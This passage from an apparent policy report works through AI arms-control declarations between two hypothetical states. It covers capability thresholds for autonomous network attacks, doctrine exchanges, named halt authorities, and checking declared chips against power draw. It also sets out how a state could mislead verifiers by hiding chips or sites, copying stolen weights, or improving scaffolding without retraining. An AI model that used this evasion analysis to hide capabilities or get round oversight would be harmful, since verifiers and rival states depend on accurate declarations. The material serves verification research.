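Under this draft, Arvon's ten days of extra training would trigger a new test if they used the 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP estimated above. The duty to test would not apply to a stolen model, because the thief does no training, and is unlikely to disclose the theft.

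A "yes" would be easier to check than a "no". Once the software's makers had fixed the flaws, Arvon could release its attack files, and Belmark could confirm that they matched the earlier commitments and worked on the old versions. OpenAI said it was reporting Astra's two V8 flaws to the maintainers, which is the first half of this procedure. The files would prove that someone in Arvon had found the flaws by the declared date, but not that a model had found them without human help. Arvon's intelligence services might also object to giving up flaws they would like to use. For a "no", Belmark would have only the test record, with all the weaknesses of a low score.

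The threshold would also become outdated. Epoch AI estimates that frontier abilities become freely available in under a year, so by the autumn of 2027 an open-weight model might be able to do what Astra did. Every state with a few suitable chips could then truthfully answer "crossed", and the parties would need a higher threshold.

It is hard to find people who can sign such a declaration. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report dangerous capabilities to the government. The accord that the White House signed with leading companies in September 2026 doesn't require it either. The Commerce Department's testing centre would struggle to confirm many companies' results itself, because its budget is $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British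 counterpart.

China's government has more power over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin note that it has no central body specialising in AI safety. Responsibility is divided among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission and others. Beijing would have to choose one of them to sign the declaration and require the others to supply the facts, including those about military models. Washington would first need a law requiring its companies to report when they cross the threshold.

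## Declaring doctrine, safety procedures and intended uses

By late 2027, almost any state may have a model above the draft threshold for network attacks. Belmark will then care less about whether Arvon could attack than about whether it would. Arvon can address that concern by declaring when its armed forces may use AI, how its developers test and guard their models, and who must approve an attack.

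### Why conduct may be the better subject

Arvon needs a model that finds software flaws so that it can protect its own networks, but the same model can attack Belmark's. Belmark therefore learns little about Arvon's plans from knowing that Arvon has one. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that governments judge a rival by its capabilities and its intentions. It argues that a rival's capabilities may become harder to judge as military power moves into software, though AI could also help intelligence agencies see more. Its proposals are based on the interest all states share in avoiding a war that nobody intended.

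Conduct is sometimes easier to observe than capability. Belmark can't read the code in Arvon's unmanned patrol boats, but its sailors can see whether the boats stay out of an agreed zone. CNAS suggests a new version of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules on dangerous manoeuvres by American and Soviet warships.

Network attacks are much harder to observe. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) describes how attackers reuse one another's code, plant traces in a foreign language and work through hijacked machines. If AI agents broke into Belmark's power grid, Belmark might suspect that Arvon had broken a promise but be unable to show it.

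Rules of conduct have a mixed record. India and China made agreements in 1996 and 2005 about military behaviour on their disputed border, and their soldiers still fought there in 2020. But both sides mostly avoided firearms, as they had agreed, and CNAS thinks this probably reduced deaths. The United States and China signed similar agreements about ships and aircraft in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued.

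Military planners have traditionally thought it safer to plan against a state's army than to rely on its conduct, because a government can change its intentions overnight, while an army takes years to build. This argument is weaker for AI, because a model's capabilities can also change quickly, as when Arvon's engineers greatly improved their model's intrusion skills in ten days. The argument still holds for chips, which is a good reason to declare conduct alongside hardware.

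### Doctrine exchanges in Europe

Under the Vienna Document, each state describes its defence policy and military doctrine to the others in writing, within three months of approving its military budget. It also explains how it plans its forces and how it expects them to change. If its doctrine has not changed since last year, it can refer to the earlier text. Other states may ask questions.

States also hold seminars on doctrine. The first took place in Vienna in early 1990, and the heads of the American and Soviet armed forces, Colin Powell and Mikhail Moiseyev, attended. Officers could ask their counterparts why a supposedly defensive army trained as it did.

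Visible changes in Soviet forces made the declared doctrine more believable. The Warsaw Pact declared in 1987 that its doctrine was strictly defensive, but it still had large tank forces near the West German border. In December 1988 Gorbachev promised to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. An army needs such units mainly when it is advancing, so NATO could check the doctrine by seeing whether they left.

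The exchanges could not reveal a decision to attack. In February 2022 Ukraine used another part of the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain its troop movements near the border. Russia did not answer, and it invaded later that month. Its refusal to answer was a better warning than its officials' repeated denials that they were planning an invasion.

### What states declare about cyber tools

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) states behind the Vienna Document faced a problem with cyber tools much like the one with AI. Pleil explains that malware can be copied and sent around the world in seconds, and that governments have not agreed on what a cyberweapon is. An inspector would need access to a state's systems and might learn its weaknesses. Some intruders use only the administrative tools already on the victim's computers, so there may be no weapon to find.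 Budgets are a poor proxy because defenders and attackers buy much of the same software.

The states agreed on eleven voluntary measures in 2013 and five more in 2016, with no way to verify them. Most concern conduct or communication.

| Measure | What states do | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Consult each other when an incident causes tension | Exercises in 2024 and 2025, but no real case |
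| 7 | Share strategies, policies and how they organise cyber security | More than 200 documents by 2019, less use of the shared platform since |
| 8 | Name a contact point | About 60% of states in 2015, all but one today |
| 9 | List the terms they use and what they mean | Over 2,000 terms, but no agreed glossary |

The contact points are the clearest success, and they are easy to check. A state must report a change of contact within 30 days. OSCE staff test the network twice a year. In some tests, states only have to confirm their contact details within 24 hours, while others use an invented incident. The staff report response times without naming states. Germany has used the network since 2022 to share information about major incidents, including an attack on a company that runs computer systems for German towns.

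The effect of the policy documents is harder to judge. Each state decides how much to reveal, and most would have written a cyber strategy anyway for domestic reasons. Pleil warns against counting all such activity as a result of the measures.

The consultation procedure did well in exercises, but nobody has used it for a real incident. Russia and Ukraine are both members, and they have been at war throughout the period of the exercises. The rehearsals may still prove useful later, but there is no evidence yet that the procedure would calm a real dispute between enemies.

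The US-China incident channel could easily copy the communication tests. If the United States calls the Chinese contact twice a year and gets an answer within an hour, it has checked one part of China's declaration without sending an inspector.

### Proposals for AI

Proposals for confidence-building measures on AI also focus on conduct. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, organised for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants suggested crisis hotlines, incident reports, published descriptions of models, marks that identify AI-generated content, joint exercises, and shared data sets and tests.

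The workshop report argues that safety research is separate from capability research, so rivals can share the first without giving away the second. This is partly true. Belmark benefits if Arvon's agents stay inside their test environment, so Arvon has little reason to hide a good method of containing them. The distinction is less clear for weapons. CNAS points out that if Arvon teaches Belmark to test military AI properly, Belmark gets fewer accidents but also more effective weapons.

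In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas asked state delegates from every region to score ten possible measures from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and for likely impact. None of the ten involved declaring how much AI a state had.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
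| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for the riskiest uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how the state reviews whether AI weapons are legal | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates liked national strategies best but expected politically binding principles on risky uses to have more effect. The differences are small, and Puscas cautions that the scores don't represent all states. Military talks on doctrine scored well for both popularity and expected effect, which suggests they would be a realistic place to start.

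### What governments have declared about military AI

The broadest declaration so far is the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. Nearly sixty states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing states say that senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses of military AI, that forces should test systems throughout their working lives, and that operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

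The declaration's text changed before most states endorsed it. The version that the United States published in February 2023 called for human control over all actions critical to decisions about nuclear weapons, but the November version left this out. Anyone who had kept the first version could have seen the change, but the declaration didn't require the United States to explain it.

On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement did not define human control or provide a way to check it.

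Such a statement is fairly safe to accept. CNAS, which had proposed a similar agreement in 2021, argued that most states would sign only if they already kept humans in charge of launch decisions, so a rival would lose little by wrongly believing them. The main exception is a state that fears an attack could kill all its leaders at once. It might want a system that retaliates automatically, and so might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automatic system of this kind, called Perimeter.

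The understanding that Presidents Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 covers much more, but its limits are unclear. In the same interview, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". He then said that neither side should launch a major operation without a human involved, according to Reuters.

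Under the broadest of these versions, an officer would have to take part each time a ship's defences chose which incoming missile to shoot down. Under the narrowest, an officer could order an attack and leave a thousand drones to pick their own targets. Without a written text, nobody can check which version the presidents meant.

The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced are even vaguer. KJZZ described them as a new move for Trump, who had insisted that regulating AI would slow American companies and help China. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could agree on at least one written sentence about military decisions.

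### How easily a promise changes

Promises about conduct often don't bind the states that make them. In 1982 the Soviet Union promised never to use nuclear weapons first. After German reunification, East German military records showed that the Warsaw Pact had practised using them first. Russia dropped the promise in 1993.

Pleil notes that breaking a public promise can damage a state's reputation and its relations with others. Officials who want more caution can also quote their government's promise to their superiors. But CNAS warns that principles "ring hollow" when a state plainly acts against them, and this can weaken the principles for everyone else.

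A sincere promise can change too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. It included a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under it Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

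There is a reasonable argument for this change, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But the change makes the pledge weakest when competition is closest. Suppose Arvon and Belmark both promise to pause if they can't control their models, unless the other is close behind. If they are about level, neither will pause, and both will have kept their promises.

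Anthropic published the new version, so anyone could compare it with the old one. A defence ministry may keep its procedures secret, and a rival then could not tell that a declared procedure had changed.

Shoker and colleagues see it as an advantage that confidence-building measures are easy to modify or discard, because AI changes quickly and states are more willing to accept commitments they can leave. But this flexibility also means that a state's declared rules could change without warning to its rivals. Requiring states to announce changes in advance would make it easier to keep the flexibility while giving rivals time to respond.

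### Making a statement checkable

Arvon can tie a promise to things that Belmark can see, or that someone else can check.

A policy set in law is harder to change than one announced in a speech, and laws are usually public. In December 2024 the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A foreign government can read this law and will probably notice if Congress repeals it. But the law only states a policy and sets no penalty for violating it. A law would also reassure a rival much less if it came from a state whose courts and parliament can't restrain the government.

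If Arvon names an official who can halt a system, Belmark has someone to ask and can more easily notice if Arvon dismisses them. The declaration should also say who can overrule the official. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain systems before development and again before use, but the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, which could arise in a crisis, when a rival would most want the review to happen.

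An outside audit can test whether people follow the rule. Suppose Arvon requires an officer to approve each target that an AI system selects, and auditors check *n* records chosen at random. If a share *q* of the records lack a proper approval, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 60 records, the auditors would almost certainly notice if a fifth of the approvals were missing. They would have a 95% chance of noticing if 5% were missing, but only a 45% chance if 1% were. They would find nothing if Arvon kept the worst cases out of the records. Auditors from Arvon's own government would also be less convincing to Belmark than auditors from a neutral state.

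A published change log shows when a rule changes and why. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a new version of their safety framework, with a justification, within 30 days of making a material change to it. A state could do better by giving notice before a change takes effect. Ninety days' notice would give Belmark time to object or adjust its plans, although Arvon would probably insist on an exception for war.

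### One sentence, weak and strong

A typical declaration might contain this sentence:

> Arvon is committed to the responsible use of AI and will keep humans involved in military decisions.

Almost any state could sign this, whatever it planned to do. A stronger version would be:

> Section 9 of the Automated Weapons Act, in force since 1 March, bars Arvon agencies from using AI to fire on people or enter a foreign computer network until a named officer has approved that particular target. Inspector General Ilse Maren can halt any system that breaks this rule. Corland's audit office checks 60 randomly chosen approvals every quarter. Arvon will publish any change to the rule 90 days before it takes effect.

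| Part of the sentence | What Belmark can check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Its text and whether it is in force | Secret orders or emergency powers override it |
| A named officer for each target | Samples of approvals, through the auditors | Officers approve without looking |
| The inspector general | Whether she is still in office and has ever halted a system | A minister overrules her |
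| Corland's auditors | Their reports | Arvon hides some records from them |
| Notice of changes | The published text | Arvon changes its practice but not the rule |

The word "agency" matters because a rule covering only the armed forces would leave out Arvon's intelligence services, which are the most likely to break into foreign networks. The approval records should also show how long each decision took. An officer who approves 600 targets in a ten-hour shift has one minute for each and may be giving them little thought.

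Suppose again that 20 of 100 states that look like Arvon are planning to let AI attack without approval. All 100 would sign the weak sentence, so Arvon's signature would leave Belmark's estimate at 20%. If 60 of the 80 honest states would sign the strong sentence but only 4 of the other 20 would, a signature would lower the estimate to about 6%. These figures are invented, and the real effect depends on how much harder the sentence is for a dishonest state to sign than for an honest one.

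Honest states might have military reasons for refusing to sign. If Belmark knows that Arvon requires an officer to approve every target, it can send more drones than Arvon's officers can handle. Arvon could limit this danger by declaring an exemption for defences against incoming missiles and drones. Belmark can watch how those defences behave in exercises, but it will have to rely on the auditors to check most of the rest of the declaration.

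## A specimen declaration and how to check it

Arvon could include its sentence about halting its own systems in a longer declaration that also covers chips, data centres, test results and threshold status. The page below is what it might send Belmark. It is a fair first attempt by a cautious ministry, but Belmark will find gaps in it.

| Line | Arvon's declaration to Belmark, valid for 31 January 2027 |
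|---|---|
| Scope | Every AI chip on Arvon's territory, and every model that its government, armed forces or companies hold, including models trained elsewhere |
| Chips | 1,000,000 H100-equivalents on Arvon's territory, counted from delivery. Arvon companies own another 100,000 in Corland and rent 60,000 of them to a Belmark company |
| Sites | Four sites above 10 megawatts (Harrow, Teln, Oster and Vale). An annex gives coordinates, average power draw and H100-equivalents for each, and one total for all smaller sites |
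| Tests | The strongest model, version of 4 January, solved 12 of 100 unpublished network-intrusion tasks, with one attempt at each and safeguards off. Three engineers spent two weeks improving its instructions |
| Threshold | Attacking well-defended networks without human help: not crossed in testing. The model took control of one of the ten agreed systems (three would be a crossing) |
| Halt authority | Inspector General Ilse Maren can halt any AI system that fires on people or enters a foreign network without a named officer's approval. Her duty officer answers the telephone day and night |

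### Chips against electricity

Belmark can't count the chips, but it can compare the declared number with the power figures in the annex. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, so the million Arvon declared should draw about 1,000 megawatts. The figures in the annex add up to 1,400 megawatts.

If the extra 400 megawatts all powered undeclared chips, Arvon would have another 400,000 H100-equivalents. At a third of their top speed, these could complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in under three months. The 400,000 figure may be too low, because Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing power per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year, and Arvon would probably hide its newest chips.

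There are several innocent explanations, and each could account for much of the gap:

- Cooling. One H100 uses 700 watts by itself, which leaves only 300 for the server around it, the network and the cooling. Scher and Thiergart put 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. On that figure Arvon's million would draw 1,300 megawatts.
- Older or less efficient chips. Huawei's campus at Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts of computing equipment per H100-equivalent. If a little over a third of Arvon's stock were like that, the gap would disappear.
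- Other loads. The same buildings may house ordinary servers for banks and ministries, which a count of AI chips leaves out.
- A clerical slip. Data centres draw 60–80% of their capacity on average. If an official copied capacity figures from the permits, the real draw is somewhere between 840 and 1,120 megawatts.

Arvon supplied both numbers, so it should be able to explain the mismatch. If the 1,400 megawatts were instead Belmark's own estimate from satellite photographs, the likely error in that estimate alone could account for the difference.

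The mismatch is still weak evidence of cheating. A state that hides chips inside a declared site can't understate the site's power by much, because rivals can see the cooling equipment, so its declared power may well not match its declared chips. But it could avoid the mismatch by claiming that its chips are old. Suppose 40% of cheating states and 30% of honest ones would declare figures with this mismatch. Then seeing it would raise Belmark's estimate of the chance of cheating only from 20% to 25%.

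Working through the annex site by site narrows the problem. Arvon supplied the second and third columns, and Belmark calculated the last.

| Site | Average draw (MW) | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow | 400 | 300,000 | 1.33 |
| Teln | 370 | 300,000 | 1.23 |
| Oster | 330 | 250,000 | 1.32 |
| Vale | 235 | 100,000 | 2.35 |
| All smaller sites | 65 | 50,000 | 1.30 |
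| Total | 1,400 | 1,000,000 | 1.40 |

Every site except Vale draws close to Scher and Thiergart's 1.3 kilowatts per declared H100-equivalent. At that rate Vale should draw 130 megawatts, so about 105 megawatts are unexplained, enough for roughly 80,000 more H100-equivalents. That is a fifth of the original concern, and it is limited to one site. A careful cheat would have spread its hidden chips evenly over all the sites, where their power draw would look like slightly inefficient cooling, so the normal ratios at Harrow, Teln and Oster don't completely rule out hidden chips there.

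Belmark should therefore ask something narrow:

> How many AI chips of each model were at Vale on 31 January, and how much of the site's 235 megawatts went to those chips, to other computers and to cooling?

If asked whether it was hiding chips, Arvon would say no either way, but one visitor could check its answer to the narrow question. If Vale's 100,000 H100-equivalents are Huawei 910Bs, there should be about 286,000 of them, compared with only 40,000 if they are Nvidia B300s. Inefficient chips are a plausible answer, because the site's figures fit if about three-quarters of its computing power comes from hardware like Horinger's.

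Belmark also needs a deadline for Arvon's answers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a question and five days to answer it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but they chose a shorter deadline because AI moves faster. An unresolved question can lead to an inspection, with access within 24 hours. Arvon has signed no such agreement, so Belmark can only ask to visit.

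### Checking the other lines

The Corland entry is the easiest to verify, because the tenant is a Belmark company and Belmark can ask it how many chips it rents. If the numbers match, that suggests Arvon's officials keep decent accounts, though not that they declare everything.

Arvon declares a million H100-equivalents, which could finish a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP every eight hours, or about a thousand in a year, but it reports tests on one model. Most of the chips are probably serving customers, but Belmark should still ask how many runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP Arvon made last year and how many of the resulting models it tested.

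The test and threshold lines are also in some tension. The model took over one of the ten systems after only two weeks of work by three engineers, and taking over three would have crossed the threshold. "Cannot rule out" would have been more candid than "not crossed in testing", and Belmark can ask Arvon why it didn't choose that answer.

Belmark can check the halt authority by telephoning the duty officer at three in the morning. The test takes little effort, and real governments could fail it. In mid-November 2026, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the American and Chinese mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents was not yet operational, and communication had relied largely on senior officials contacting each other directly.

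### Three declarations that mislead

Even if Arvon answers the question about Vale satisfactorily, Belmark could still be wrong about Arvon in at least three ways. In the table below, Arvon improves its model with better scaffolding, runs a model it copied from Belmark, or omits a data centre with 30,000 H100-equivalents from its declaration.

| Line | Better scaffolding | Copied weights | Omitted site |
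|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | True | True | Short by 3% |
| Sites | True | True | False |
| Tests | True for January, now out of date | Omits the strongest model | True, unless the site produced a better model |
| Threshold | Perhaps wrong, without Arvon knowing | False if the copied model has crossed | Same as for tests |
| Halt authority | True | True | Perhaps empty, if Maren doesn't know about the site |

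Better scaffolding is the only one of these that involves no dishonesty. In February Arvon's engineers give the model a better way to keep notes. They train nothing, so the weights, the commitment to them, the chips and the power draw all stay the same. If the change helped as much as OpenAI's two settings helped GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, the model would now solve about 35 of the 100 tasks instead of 12. The same gain on the ten agreed systems would take it from one to about three, which would count as a crossing.

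No line in the declaration would show this, because the draft threshold requires testing only when there is a training run, and there hasn't been one. Scher and colleagues anticipate the problem in their treaty, which would have an international technical body track new ways to draw out ability, because a new prompting method might make an old model much better at a critical task. Without such a body, Arvon would have to promise to repeat the tests every three months with its best current scaffolding. Belmark could also try newly published techniques on open-weight models to estimate roughly how out of date Arvon's January score was.

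If Arvon has copied Belmark's best model and left it out, the declaration is false, because the scope line covers models trained elsewhere. The chip and site lines can still be accurate, so an inspector who counted every chip would find nothing wrong. Belmark might give inspectors a cryptographic commitment to its own weights and ask them to look for a matching file, but after a few minutes of further training, Arvon's copy would no longer match.

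Logs would not settle the matter either. Barnett points out that ordinary training already leaves many copies of a model on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier in the run, and that someone might extract weights through physical signals from the hardware. A developer could do this to its own machines much more easily than an outsider. Belmark's best chance of discovering the theft is in its own security records. Baker and colleagues suggest that open sources could also show signs of undeclared AI use through its economic, scientific or military effects, though by then the model would already be in use.

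The omitted site would draw about 39 megawatts and could complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 12 days. Comparing the declaration's lines with one another doesn't reveal the omission, because Arvon has left the site out of both the chip total and the power total, so the two still agree. The missing 3% is also far smaller than the uncertainty in outside estimates of a national chip stock.

Belmark has to check the site line against the sites that actually exist. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images, supplier records, power data and inspections as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents. They would also send inspectors to aluminium smelters, which use enough electricity to disguise a data centre. Baker and colleagues add that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so their suppliers' records may expose a site. They also say inspectors should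 check buildings for hidden rooms.

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence if Arvon has tried to hide the site. If Belmark's search would find only 30% of disguised sites, finding nothing would lower its suspicion only from 20% to about 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of this size, so Belmark probably shouldn't be much more reassured than that.

### What to declare first

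Arvon need not send all of this at once. Scher and colleagues describe how the United States and China might build up to their treaty, though they call the sequence hypothetical and don't recommend it. The two leaders would begin with a joint statement on uses of AI to avoid, including a promise not to be the first to attack power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems with AI. Each government would start tracking its own chips and research and make limited declarations about them.

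In the next stage, the two governments would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the locations and capacities of data centres, but not weights or algorithms. The governments would also give each other notice of very large training runs and deployments. They would wait until after that to negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.

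In 2026, Barnett proposed that governments share with each other the locations of their major AI data centres and updates on their internal AI capabilities. He argued that this would lay the diplomatic groundwork for verification and help each state judge whether its rival was close to building a catastrophically dangerous system.

A rival can check one of Barnett's two items much more easily than the other. Belmark can compare a list of large sites with photographs within weeks. It has little reason to believe an update on internal capabilities that reports low ones, and one that reports high ones may cause alarm. But the update addresses the fear directly, while Belmark would learn nothing about Arvon's better scaffolding from a site list. A sensible order for Arvon would be to declare the contact and halt authority first, then the large sites, then chips by model, and test results last.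 By then Belmark would have a record of how Arvon answers questions, though this wouldn't prove the test results, since a state can be scrupulous about buildings and still lie about models.

Arvon could also phase in its site list, starting with the largest sites. The treaty plan by Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, and would allow two years for the rest. The largest clusters are the easiest to find and hold most of the chips. A voluntary exchange would move more slowly, but the same reasoning applies.

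The American and Chinese governments have an incident channel and an unwritten understanding about military decisions, which leaves them close to the first of Scher and colleagues' stages.

### Does openness help the side that is behind?

A government that leads in AI may refuse because its rival could use the cooperation to catch up, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes. According to The Straits Times, President Trump similarly said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

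The test line carries the greatest danger, because a rival could use Arvon's elicitation methods itself. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that sharing such information with more people makes a leak more likely, even among friendly governments, and that companies that lose trust may stop telling their own government what it needs to know. By contrast, if Belmark is behind, it gains little from learning that Arvon has 300,000 H100-equivalents at Harrow, because it would still have to buy its own chips.

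So Arvon can answer part of the objection by choosing what to declare. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states could also, with fairly little effort, limit what inspections reveal.

The other part of the reply is that a leader may be safer if its rival knows where it stands. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, modelled two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each has some level of ability, *x*, and chooses how much effort to put into safety, *s*. Safety slows it down, so its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The first state wins with probability

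e<sup>*mk*₁</sup> ÷ (e<sup>*mk*₁</sup> + e<sup>*mk*₂</sup>).

The number *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much a small lead matters. A state ahead by 0.5 wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and over 99% of the time if *m* is 10. The winner then uses the technology and may cause a disaster that hurts both states if it neglected safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which each state knows only its own ability with races in which both abilities are public. States that discover they are far apart in ability compete less, while those that discover they are close cut back on safety to win. On balance, public information makes a disaster less likely, unless the race is highly decisive. As an example of what ignorance can do, they cite the atomic bomb, which Einstein said in 1947 he would have done nothing for had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

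The model gives mixed results for the United States and China. The American lead in hardware is wide, but the lead in AI models may be only about six months, so the model would support exchanging chip and site figures over test scores. However, it gives each state a single level of ability, not separate levels for chips and software, and it assumes that public information is true. Beijing has also known about the hardware gap for years without losing interest in the race. In the model, openness is more dangerous when the race is decisive, as it would be if Trump is right that "whoever wins AI wins".

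Helping the laggard can sometimes help the leader too. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise *Safety Not Guaranteed* as finding that a wider gap between bitter rivals makes the race riskier. A laggard that expects to lose badly has less reason to be careful. If Belmark is a bitter rival that trails Arvon, Arvon may therefore want Belmark to know how to contain its own agents, even if that knowledge makes Belmark's AI a little more useful. If Belmark is weak or only moderately hostile, Arvon has reason to keep its methods to itself, because in the paper's model such a laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.
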